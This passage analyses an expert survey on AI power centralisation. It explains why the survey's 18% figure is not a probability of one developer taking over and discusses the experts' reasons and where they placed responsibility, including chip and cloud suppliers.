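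The 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a first-mover takeover, because the survey did not ask how likely one developer was to gain decisive power. Its definition of power centralisation includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. "Catastrophic" could mean authoritarian lock-in or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is far less than a takeover. Forecasting tournaments that used a narrower definition, counting only catastrophes with more than 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

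The experts' reasons are more useful than the percentage for judging the chance of a takeover. They cited economies of scale in computing power, advantages that compound once a company has access to the best models, and commercial and political power that reinforce each other. One wrote that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". When discussing the most severe risks in general, experts also mentioned pressure to race and the advantages of moving first. These reasons are similar to the premises of the takeover argument, but the experts did not estimate how long a leader could stay ahead.

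The experts considered AI users extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. Across nearly all the risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little to the companies that supply chips and cloud computing. This judgement is questionable for power centralisation, because those companies could cut off a developer that rents chips from them faster than a regulator could pass a rule.
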